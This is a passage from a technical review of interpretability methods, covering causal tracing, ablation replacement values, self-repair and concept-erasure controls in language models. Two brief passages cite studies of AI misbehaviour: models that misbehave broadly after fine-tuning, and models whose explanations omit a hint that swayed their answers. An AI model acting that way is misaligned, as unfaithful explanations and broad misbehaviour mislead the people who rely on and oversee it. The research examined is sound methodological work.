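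This may partly explain why the MLP peak shrinks. If the middle-layer MLPs retrieve both general information about landmarks and the location of a particular landmark, noise removes both, while replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Kinkakuji Temple changes only the location. The higher peak under noise would then correctly measure a broader function. Zhang and Nanda's experiments do not distinguish this explanation from the off-distribution one.

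The choice of token to replace also affects the result. In the sentence about John and Mary, corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three main copying heads. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead revealed all three under almost every combination of method and metric.

Token replacement doesn't guarantee ordinary activations throughout, either. Both prompts are normal text, but the restoration run still mixes activations from two runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three other popular intervention methods, including sparse autoencoders, could also produce activations that diverge from natural ones.

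### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda compared this metric with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a language model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, for example the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Kyoto".

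The choice affects the claim about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP windows over all layers in GPT-2 XL, then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise, the last subject token is more important than the middle ones by one metric and less important by the other. With token replacement, it is more important by both metrics, and the existing gap in its favor widens, even though the peak across layers is flatter.

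Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer, because probability can't fall below zero. When token replacement had cut the probability of the right name to 0.03, no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant a drop of about 0.027. One head that other researchers had identified as harmful lowered the probability by 0.022, so it was detected only when they measured the logit difference instead.

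Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it over other metrics when the metrics disagree, but they note that a patch can improve it without restoring any knowledge of the right answer. After token replacement, the model is often confident in the wrong answer, and a patch that merely damages the model can reduce that confidence. They suggest checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

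### Single layers or windows

Restoring a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared these sums with the effects of restoring whole windows. When they used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, the peaks for windows of three, five and ten layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Restoring single layers produced a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

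Some of this gap may come from using probability as the metric. Suppose the correct answer starts at 5% and each of five layers raises its logit by 1, with all other logits fixed. Each layer alone raises the probability by about 7.5 points, or 37.6 points in total, but all five together raise it by 84 points. The metric can't account for the whole gap, since the effect of restoring a window typically exceeds the sum of the single-layer effects by at least 20% across the combinations of metrics and corruption methods. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window blocks corrupted information from passing through it, or that the layers do something together that none can do alone. In either case, a peak for a window does not show that a fact is stored in the layer at its centre.

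Meng and colleagues' claim about middle layers changed most, since its sharp peak depended on both the noise and the patching windows. Their emphasis on the last subject token held up with token replacement, though only modestly when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda did not retest the claim that MLPs matter more than attention for recalling facts, because they patched only MLPs in their experiments on factual prompts.

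### Locating a fact and editing it

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, we would expect edits to work best in the same place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer.

The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

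ROME edits were so successful at every layer except the last that there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But tracing did no better with editing methods and goals that left more variance unexplained, where it accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task designed to resemble causal tracing.

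Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise, so the noise baseline does not explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. They interpret the mismatch to mean that tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, whereas editing depends on where an intervention can best change the output. An edit at one layer may override information that has built up at others. Tracing can therefore locate information correctly and still be a poor guide to editing, and a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stored the fact at that location.

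Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthened the second point with an experiment on truthfulness. They selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads worked much better than adding one at random heads. But this comparison was misleading, because when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. They then optimised edits for 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of these edits were as effective as fine-tuning the model.

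### Causal tracing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers studying circuits now treat the choice of corruption as part of the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that different corruptions can produce different circuits from the same model and task, and that swapping in real inputs is usually more realistic but requires suitable pairs of inputs. Noise remains common in research on factual recall, sometimes alongside newer metrics. For example, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses noise and measures the logit difference between the true answer and a false one.

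The original pattern appears in some newer models but not others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared several model families using noise at three standard deviations. Early MLPs had large effects in GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers mattered more in small Qwen-based models. Holding those attention layers at their corrupted values barely reduced the effect, which seemed to contradict this result, but zeroing their outputs supported it. The paper doesn't repeat the comparison with token replacement, so some of the difference between families could depend on the noise.

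Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used the same noise level on a larger Qwen model, a Llama model and two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the main early site was in the MLPs at the last subject token. Measuring gradients and disabling MLPs pointed to the same region, so the finding doesn't depend on restoration alone. They still chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly, because the best layers overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly.

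Tracing a fact to a single layer looks much less reliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location using three wordings and got layers 12, 16 and 20. This is only one fact, but the result fits the weak single-layer peaks that Zhang and Nanda found.

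## Circuits found by ablation and the value put in place of a component

Causal tracing restores single components in a corrupted run. Researchers who look for circuits usually do the reverse, removing components from an intact run to see which ones are unnecessary. Because later layers always receive some vector, researchers have to replace a removed component's output with another value, and that value affects which components look important.

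A circuit is a small part of a model's network of components that researchers believe performs a particular task. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects two nodes when one's output feeds into the other through the residual stream. The best-known example is the circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary.

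A circuit is faithful to the extent that it matches the whole model's performance on the task. Researchers usually test this by ablating everything outside the circuit. For the IOI circuit, they measure how much of the logit difference between the correct name and the other name remains:

faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the full model)

A score above 100% means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. A negative score means it favours the wrong name.

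### What each value removes and keeps

Write a(x) for a component's output on input x. The four main replacements are:

| Ablation | Value put in place of a(x) | What it removes | What it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | everything, including any constant part | keeps nothing |
| Mean | E[a(X)], the average over a dataset | whatever varies across the dataset | keeps whatever is constant across it |
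| Resample | a(x′), the output on another input x′ | whatever is specific to x | keeps the constant part, adds information about x′ |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that does the least damage on the task | whatever varies across the dataset | keeps or adds whatever constant helps most |

Mean ablation preserves the information that is constant across the dataset. If every prompt calls for a name, it preserves the information that a name comes next and removes only the information about which name, whereas zero ablation removes both.

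In resample ablation, some researchers draw the second input x′ at random, while others use matched pairs of prompts, as in token replacement. The paired version, often called counterfactual ablation, removes less information because the two prompts share most of their words.

Suppose a component outputs 10 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half. The later layers subtract 11 and use the result as the logit difference between two answers, A and B. When the component outputs 12, the model gives A a probability of 73%, and when it outputs 10, the model gives B 73%. The component therefore contributes a single yes-or-no distinction, which three of the ablations remove as follows:

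- Mean ablation sets the output to 11, so the model gives each answer 50%. The average KL divergence from the original output is 0.11.
- Resample ablation picks 10 or 12 at random. Half the time nothing changes, and half the time the model switches to the opposite answer. The average KL divergence is 0.23.
- Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which makes the logit difference −11. The model gives B more than 99.99% on every input, and the average KL divergence is 4.9.

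Zero ablation makes the component look 44 times as important as mean ablation does, although both remove the same information. Nearly all of zero ablation's effect comes from the zero itself, which the later layers never normally receive and which happens to push the output very strongly toward B.

The mean can also cause problems, because it may be a value the component never outputs, like 11 here. It works in this example because the later layers are linear up to the logit difference. A nonlinear layer could distort the result when given a value halfway between the usual ones. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the model is linear in the component's output and the damage is measured by squared distance.

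Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most attention neurons in the language model RoBERTa have outputs centred on zero, but a minority don't, including one whose output distribution has two peaks, both away from zero. They proposed replacing each neuron's output with its most common value, which they call peak ablation. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. With values from unrelated inputs, such as random characters, accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%.

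No replacement value did the least damage in every case. Peak, mean and zero ablation were statistically indistinguishable in a vision model, and when Pochinkov and colleagues ablated 90% of the attention neurons in RoBERTa, setting them to zero did less damage than setting them to their peak value.

### How much the scores of published circuits change

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect. They then retested three published circuits.

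One of the choices is between nodes and edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the IOI circuit, described it as a set of edges at particular token positions. But they tested it by ablating nodes, using mean values and respecting the token positions, and got a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied this test:

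| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified token positions |
| Use resampled values instead of means | lower (p = 0.00001 for nodes, not significant for edges) |
| Ignore the specified token positions | lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the correct name second | higher than for prompts that mention it first |
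| Average the percentages for each prompt | much higher than the percentage of the averages |

Only the test that best fits the circuit's description, with edges and specified positions, has a median well over 100%. A score that high suggests that the circuit leaves out components of the model that work against the correct name.

The last row concerns only how the score is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% when the averages are compared. But its scores on the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

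An average score can also hide large differences between prompts. The middle half of the IOI scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because the score divides by it.

The other two circuits' scores also depended on how they were tested. One of these circuits completes the documentation of Python functions in a small attention-only model. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, this circuit scored much better if they used mean values instead of resampled ones. Keeping to its specified token positions lowered its score, though doing the same for the IOI circuit raised that circuit's score.

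The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating the whole model with means leaves it guessing, with about 33% accuracy. Ablating it with resampled values gives 0%, because the other prompt always concerns an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% with resampled values. (The researchers who published it wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, and did not claim to have the full circuit.)

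Even a fully understood model doesn't have a single correct circuit. Tracr models are tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training. In one Tracr model, an edge carries only the position of each token, which doesn't vary between inputs. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it.

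An earlier benchmark had used the zero-ablation circuit to grade three automated search methods that relied on resample ablation, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues had all three methods score edges and graded them against the resample-ablation circuit, every method recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the ablation value is part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation tests whether the IOI circuit can perform the whole task, including predicting that a name comes next, while mean ablation tests only whether it can choose the right name. On this view, the original 87% is a valid score for the narrower claim. But this doesn't justify all of the variation. The number of prompts used to compute a mean, for example, has nothing to do with what the circuit is supposed to do.

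### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that a measure of importance should show how well the model could have done without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm performance. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or as something it never saw in training. In the example of the component that outputs 10 or 12, mean ablation only deletes information, while resample and zero ablation also spoof.

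To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's output with the constant

a* = argmin_r E[L(M(X; a = r), M(X))]

where M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X; a = r) is its output when the component's value is r, and L is the KL divergence between the two. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the constant a*. A random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage done by individual constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage a replacement does beyond that of a* to spoofing.

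They measured the effect of ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on the IOI task:

| Ablation | Average KL divergence | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
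| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, spoofing accounts for 89% of the effect of zero ablation on the median component, 82% for resample ablation and 67% for mean ablation. The choice of ablation method also changes how components rank. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier measures where suitable pairs of prompts exist. Optimal ablation comes closest to its ranking, and zero ablation gives a quite different one.

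They also tested circuits of 1,000 edges, out of 32,491 in the model. When they ablated the rest of the model with optimal constants, the best circuit's KL divergence was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. Optimal constants also made the IOI circuit that researchers had mapped by hand compare much better with circuits found by automated search. With the other ablation methods, the search found smaller circuits whose KL divergence was 84% to 85% lower than the hand-mapped circuit's. With optimal ablation, the KL divergence of the best circuit of the same size was only 29% lower.

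Li and Janson take this as further evidence for their method, reasoning that careful manual work probably found the important components. The evidence is fairly weak, since the manual work relied on other kinds of ablation.

### Can an optimised constant hide a component's importance?

Choosing the replacement value by gradient descent may do more than delete information, because the search is for a value that makes the ablation harmless. Suppose a model uses one head to answer a question but has a second, rarely used route. A constant that switches on the second route would make the head look unimportant, even though the model normally relies on that head.

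Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely to matter much for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

The risk grows when many components receive optimised constants at once, because the constants resemble a small set of trained parameters. Li and Janson limit this risk by using one constant per node instead of one per edge, partly because separate constants for each edge might let the model compute more.

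Their own results give some reason to take the objection seriously. For the median component, the optimal effect is 89% of the counterfactual effect, but the average optimal effect is only 12% of the average counterfactual effect. The largest reductions must therefore fall mainly on the components that matter most under counterfactual ablation. Either spoofing is concentrated in those components or optimisation is compensating for their loss, and the averages don't distinguish between the two.

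Optimal ablation can also overstate a component's importance. If a component always sends a strong and exact signal, any constant put in its place will mislead the model to some extent, so the method doesn't remove all spoofing. Its result is best read as a measure of how well the model can do without the component, which is not quite the same as how much the model normally uses it.

### Is a circuit specific to its task?

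A circuit can pass tests of importance without revealing much about its task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

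For each task, they scored the model's components on 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% for each example. The task's circuit consisted of the components that were kept in at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks and another from individual MLP neurons. They scored the components with EAP-IG and RelP, two fast approximations to activation patching.

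They then ablated each circuit with zeros and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost compared with ablating a random set of equal size, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. The averages were:

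| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero (points) | Specificity gap, mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Ablating the circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG reduced task performance far more than ablating random sets, but ablating another task's circuit reduced performance about as much as ablating the task's own. A comparison with random sets alone would have made it look as if each circuit explained its task.

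The neuron circuits were much more specific but less consistent. The task's circuit covered 3.9% of the neurons in a typical example's own circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks (medians for EAP-IG).

Li and Subramani's conclusions hold under both zero and mean ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. Miller and colleagues found more sensitivity to the ablation method, but they ablated nearly everything outside the circuit, whereas Li and Subramani ablated only the circuit. The specificity gap also compares two losses under the same kind of ablation, so some of the damage from unusual values should cancel out.

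Li and Subramani varied the replacement value only when testing the circuits, not when finding them, and they didn't test resampled or optimal values. The scoring method mattered more than whether the replacement value was zero or the mean. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

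The lack of specificity is less surprising given that, in Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of components under EAP-IG included, on average, 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing that many would probably ruin performance on almost any task. The finding is good evidence against treating such a circuit as the mechanism for one task, but it doesn't rule out a smaller, more specific mechanism within it. Larger models may behave differently.

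### Later layers compensate for ablations

The replacement values considered so far mostly exaggerate a component's importance, but ablation can also understate it, because later layers may compensate for the ablated component.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's chosen answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

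In one language model, replacing an attention layer's output with outputs from other prompts often led a later attention layer to increase its own contribution. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

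Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

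Possibly 30% of this repair comes from normalisation, a step just before the logits that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

where S′ is the size after ablation. Suppose the original logit is 15 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21. If it is 1.04, the logit rises by 0.08, and removing a helpful head appears to improve the model.

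The replacement value affects how often this happens. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, Rushing and Nanda found that S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation can therefore hide a head's importance by shrinking the residual stream, but it can also exaggerate it by feeding strange values to later layers. Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem, because it selects for constants that do less damage, which favours those that trigger more compensation.

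Compensation also affects tests of whole circuits. If either of two heads can do a job, ablating one at a time makes both look unimportant, even though the model fails when both are ablated. If a circuit includes the backup head but leaves out the head that the model normally uses, the backup may take over during the test and make the circuit look faithful.

McGrath and colleagues warn that a component may be important even if ablating it has little effect, and suggest that models may be more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components. Measuring a component's direct effect as well helps reveal this compensation, but it can't replace ablation because it misses the component's effects through later layers.

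## Erasing a property from activations and the random-erasure control

Ablating a component removes everything it writes. Sometimes researchers want to remove only one kind of information from an activation, such as each word's part of speech. If the model then does worse, it presumably used that information. But almost any erasure does some damage, so the experiment needs a control, which usually erases the same number of randomly chosen directions.

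### Amnesic probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed erasing the property to find out. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
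2. Delete the directions the classifier uses by projecting the activations onto the space perpendicular to them.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until the classifiers do barely better than always guessing the most common label.

Each round of INLP deletes about as many directions as there are labels, so the total rises quickly. Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to the final layer of BERT, a language model whose activations have 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In their first experiment the word was visible in the input, so accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

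They used two controls. One deletes equally many random directions, and they counted a property as important only if erasing it did more damage than this. The other gives the property back, by attaching a vector for the correct label to each activation and retraining the output layer. The results, in percent of words predicted correctly, were:

| Erased property | Directions | Property erased | Random directions erased | Label restored |
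|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT's word predictions depend on the first four properties but not on phrase boundaries, even though probes could identify those boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy.

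The restoration control is less strict than it looks. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP may also remove unrelated properties, and that the retrained layer can use the label to compensate for the damage. Most of the restored scores are above BERT's normal accuracy, so the label and the retraining add something the model didn't have.

### Why equal rank is not equal damage

Suppose we erase k random, mutually perpendicular directions from a vector x in d dimensions. The squared cosine between x and a random direction averages 1/d, so each erased direction removes on average 1/d of the squared length of x. If Px is the part that the erasure removes, then

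E[‖Px‖²] = (k/d) · ‖x‖²

One random direction in 768 therefore removes 0.13% of the squared length on average, and 36 remove 4.7%.

Erasing a direction fitted to data can remove much more variance than erasing a random one. Erasing a unit direction u removes variance equal to uᵀΣu, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If 20% of the variance lies along one axis of a 768-dimensional space, erasing that axis removes about 150 times as much variance as erasing an average random direction. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that the learned direction carried 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance in five sets of text representations, while random directions carried 0.05% to 0.26% on average.

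The random control is therefore easy to beat. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), erasing a direction fitted to separate a concept reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, whereas erasing a random direction reduced it by about 1/d. This rules out the already unlikely possibility that erasing any direction would destroy the separation.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges the problem in its experiment on models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning. Erasing a random subspace reduced the misbehaviour by only 0.7% (interval −7.0% to 7.6%). But the tested subspace carried a much larger share of the activations than the random one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of erasing these particular directions from the effect of erasing any directions the model uses heavily. The experiment also used only one random subspace.

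Another weakness of random erasure, even when k is large, is that it shrinks every feature by a similar factor and deletes none, while a fitted erasure can delete one feature completely. For any fixed unit direction f, random erasure leaves an average of 1 − k/d of f along its original direction.

The harm from this weakening can depend heavily on the task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small transformers with 128-dimensional activations to track whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. Erasing about 96 random directions, which removes 75% of the squared length on average, reduced accuracy above chance by only 0.1%. Erasing the same number of directions found by INLP reduced it by 94.5%. But on a task that required tracking the depth of nested brackets, erasing 100 random directions reduced accuracy above chance by 59%.

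### Gentler erasers

INLP deletes far more directions than it needs to. According to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), a probe gives some weight to features other than its target even under conditions chosen to favour learning only the target, so deleting the probe's directions damages those features too. INLP repeats this deletion many times.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the property better than a constant guess. The formula in *LEACE* (2023) is

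r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses this. P projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the labels. The method relies on a proof that linear classifiers cannot detect a property if and only if the activations have the same mean for every label. With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE therefore only has to remove 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

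A simpler alternative, mean projection, deletes one direction per label, namely the difference between that label's mean activation and the mean of all the others. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original BERT experiments with all three erasers. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy after erasing the property, followed by its accuracy after erasing equally many random directions:

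| Eraser | Dependency | Fine-grained part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, the result for coarse part of speech held up, but the result for fine-grained part of speech did not, because random erasure now did more damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to randomness in INLP. Their run deleted 765 directions for fine-grained part of speech, compared with 585 in the original.

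But the control in the repeated experiment was also too strong. It erased 765 random directions from a 768-dimensional space, which leaves 3 dimensions. INLP also erased 765 directions, but they overlapped, so it removed only 617 independent dimensions. For dependency, the control erased 779 random directions, more than the space has dimensions, which leaves nothing. (In the original paper's experiment with hidden words, erasing 820 random directions produced the same 4.67% accuracy.) INLP's failure to beat random erasure is therefore weak evidence that its damage was unspecific. A fair control would have removed as many dimensions as INLP did.

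With the gentler erasers, erasing any of the three properties lowers accuracy more than the random control does, but the properties look much less important than the original experiment suggested. Erasing dependency lowers accuracy by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, down from 87 in the original. For coarse part of speech, the drop shrinks from 32 points to 7 and 4. Fine-grained part of speech, with drops of 29 and 23 points, now matters more than dependency. Elazar and colleagues had deliberately not ranked the properties, because INLP removed a different number of directions for each. Restoring the labels brings accuracy to about 97% in every case, compared with 87% for dependency after INLP.

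However, these comparisons also have the k/d problem. The cosines that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report between the original and modified activations imply that mean projection removed roughly 17% to 36% of the squared length, while its random control removed 2% to 8%. The gentler erasers do less damage to other information, but they are also compared with a much weaker control. The researchers didn't retest named entities or phrase boundaries because the data was unavailable, so the original finding that BERT doesn't use some readable properties remains unchecked.

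*LEACE* also reports that erasing part of speech from BERT with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while erasing it with LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 when they compared INLP with random erasure, so the layer 11 result does not depend on using LEACE.

Part of speech was also erased at every layer of larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, erasing it with LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure of the same rank left the loss at 0.69. An older eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised it to 3.24, so using that method alone would have exaggerated the effect. LEACE may exaggerate it too. It raised the loss of Pythia 12B to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a model would get by guessing tokens from their frequency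 alone. Losing only part-of-speech information seems unlikely to make a model predict worse than it would without context.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues used separately trained probes to check whether an intervention changed the target property without changing another. In BERT, methods that remove a property were far less reliable than methods that change its value, for example from singular to plural. No method was reliable at every layer.

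### Matching what the erasure removes

A stricter control removes as much as the tested erasure does. Researchers can match the variance removed, or the length of the vector removed from each activation. They can also enlarge a random subspace until its erasure changes the output equally on prompts unrelated to the property. (Matching on the related prompts would remove the very difference the experiment is looking for.)

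Jiang matched variance for single directions. He drew 10,000 random candidates and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction, ideally within 20%. Erasing these matched directions removed at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance across 32 combinations of model, task and random seed. Erasing the probe's direction removed close to a third of the accuracy on the bracket task, so the damage was specific to that direction. The match may be loose in some cases, though, because Jiang widened the 20% band when fewer than 200 candidates qualified. Most probe directions carried tens of times as much variance as an average random direction, and few random candidates would come close to that.

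*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) matched the length of the removed vector instead. Erasing a proposed vision-language direction in Chameleon-7B had an effect of 15.2 percentage points, compared with an average of −1.9 and a standard deviation of 3.6 for 20 random directions. This confirms the claim against a control of equal size. But activations usually have only a small component along a random direction, so matching the length requires subtracting much more than that component. The control then pushes the activation in a new direction rather than really erasing anything. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) avoids this when ablating sparse autoencoder features by adding randomly chosen features to the control set until the total removed vector has the same length as in the main ablation.

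Even a control that matches the geometry may not be enough. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a note saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. The note strongly influenced the models' answers, but they rarely mentioned it when asked to explain those answers. To test whether the explanations still depended on the note, Eftekharizadeh erased a direction that encoded which option the note named.

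In Llama 3.2 3B, this moved next-token probabilities about 0.28% as much as changing the note did. The effect was larger than that of erasing a covariance-matched direction in all three runs, even though the latter removed about 1.9 times as much. But erasing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect while removing a similar amount. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats the dependence as not established, but doesn't rule it out.

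These variance-matched and length-matched controls tested new claims, and none reversed an earlier published one. The clearest reversal in this work came from erasing a property more thoroughly. Jiang found that after deleting a probe's direction, a newly trained probe could recover the property as well as before, because other directions also carried it. Deleting a single direction on the odd-or-even task and a similar task reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the models didn't use the property. Repeated erasure with INLP reduced accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while erasing random subspaces of equal rank reduced it by at most 3.9%.

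## Subspace patching and interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

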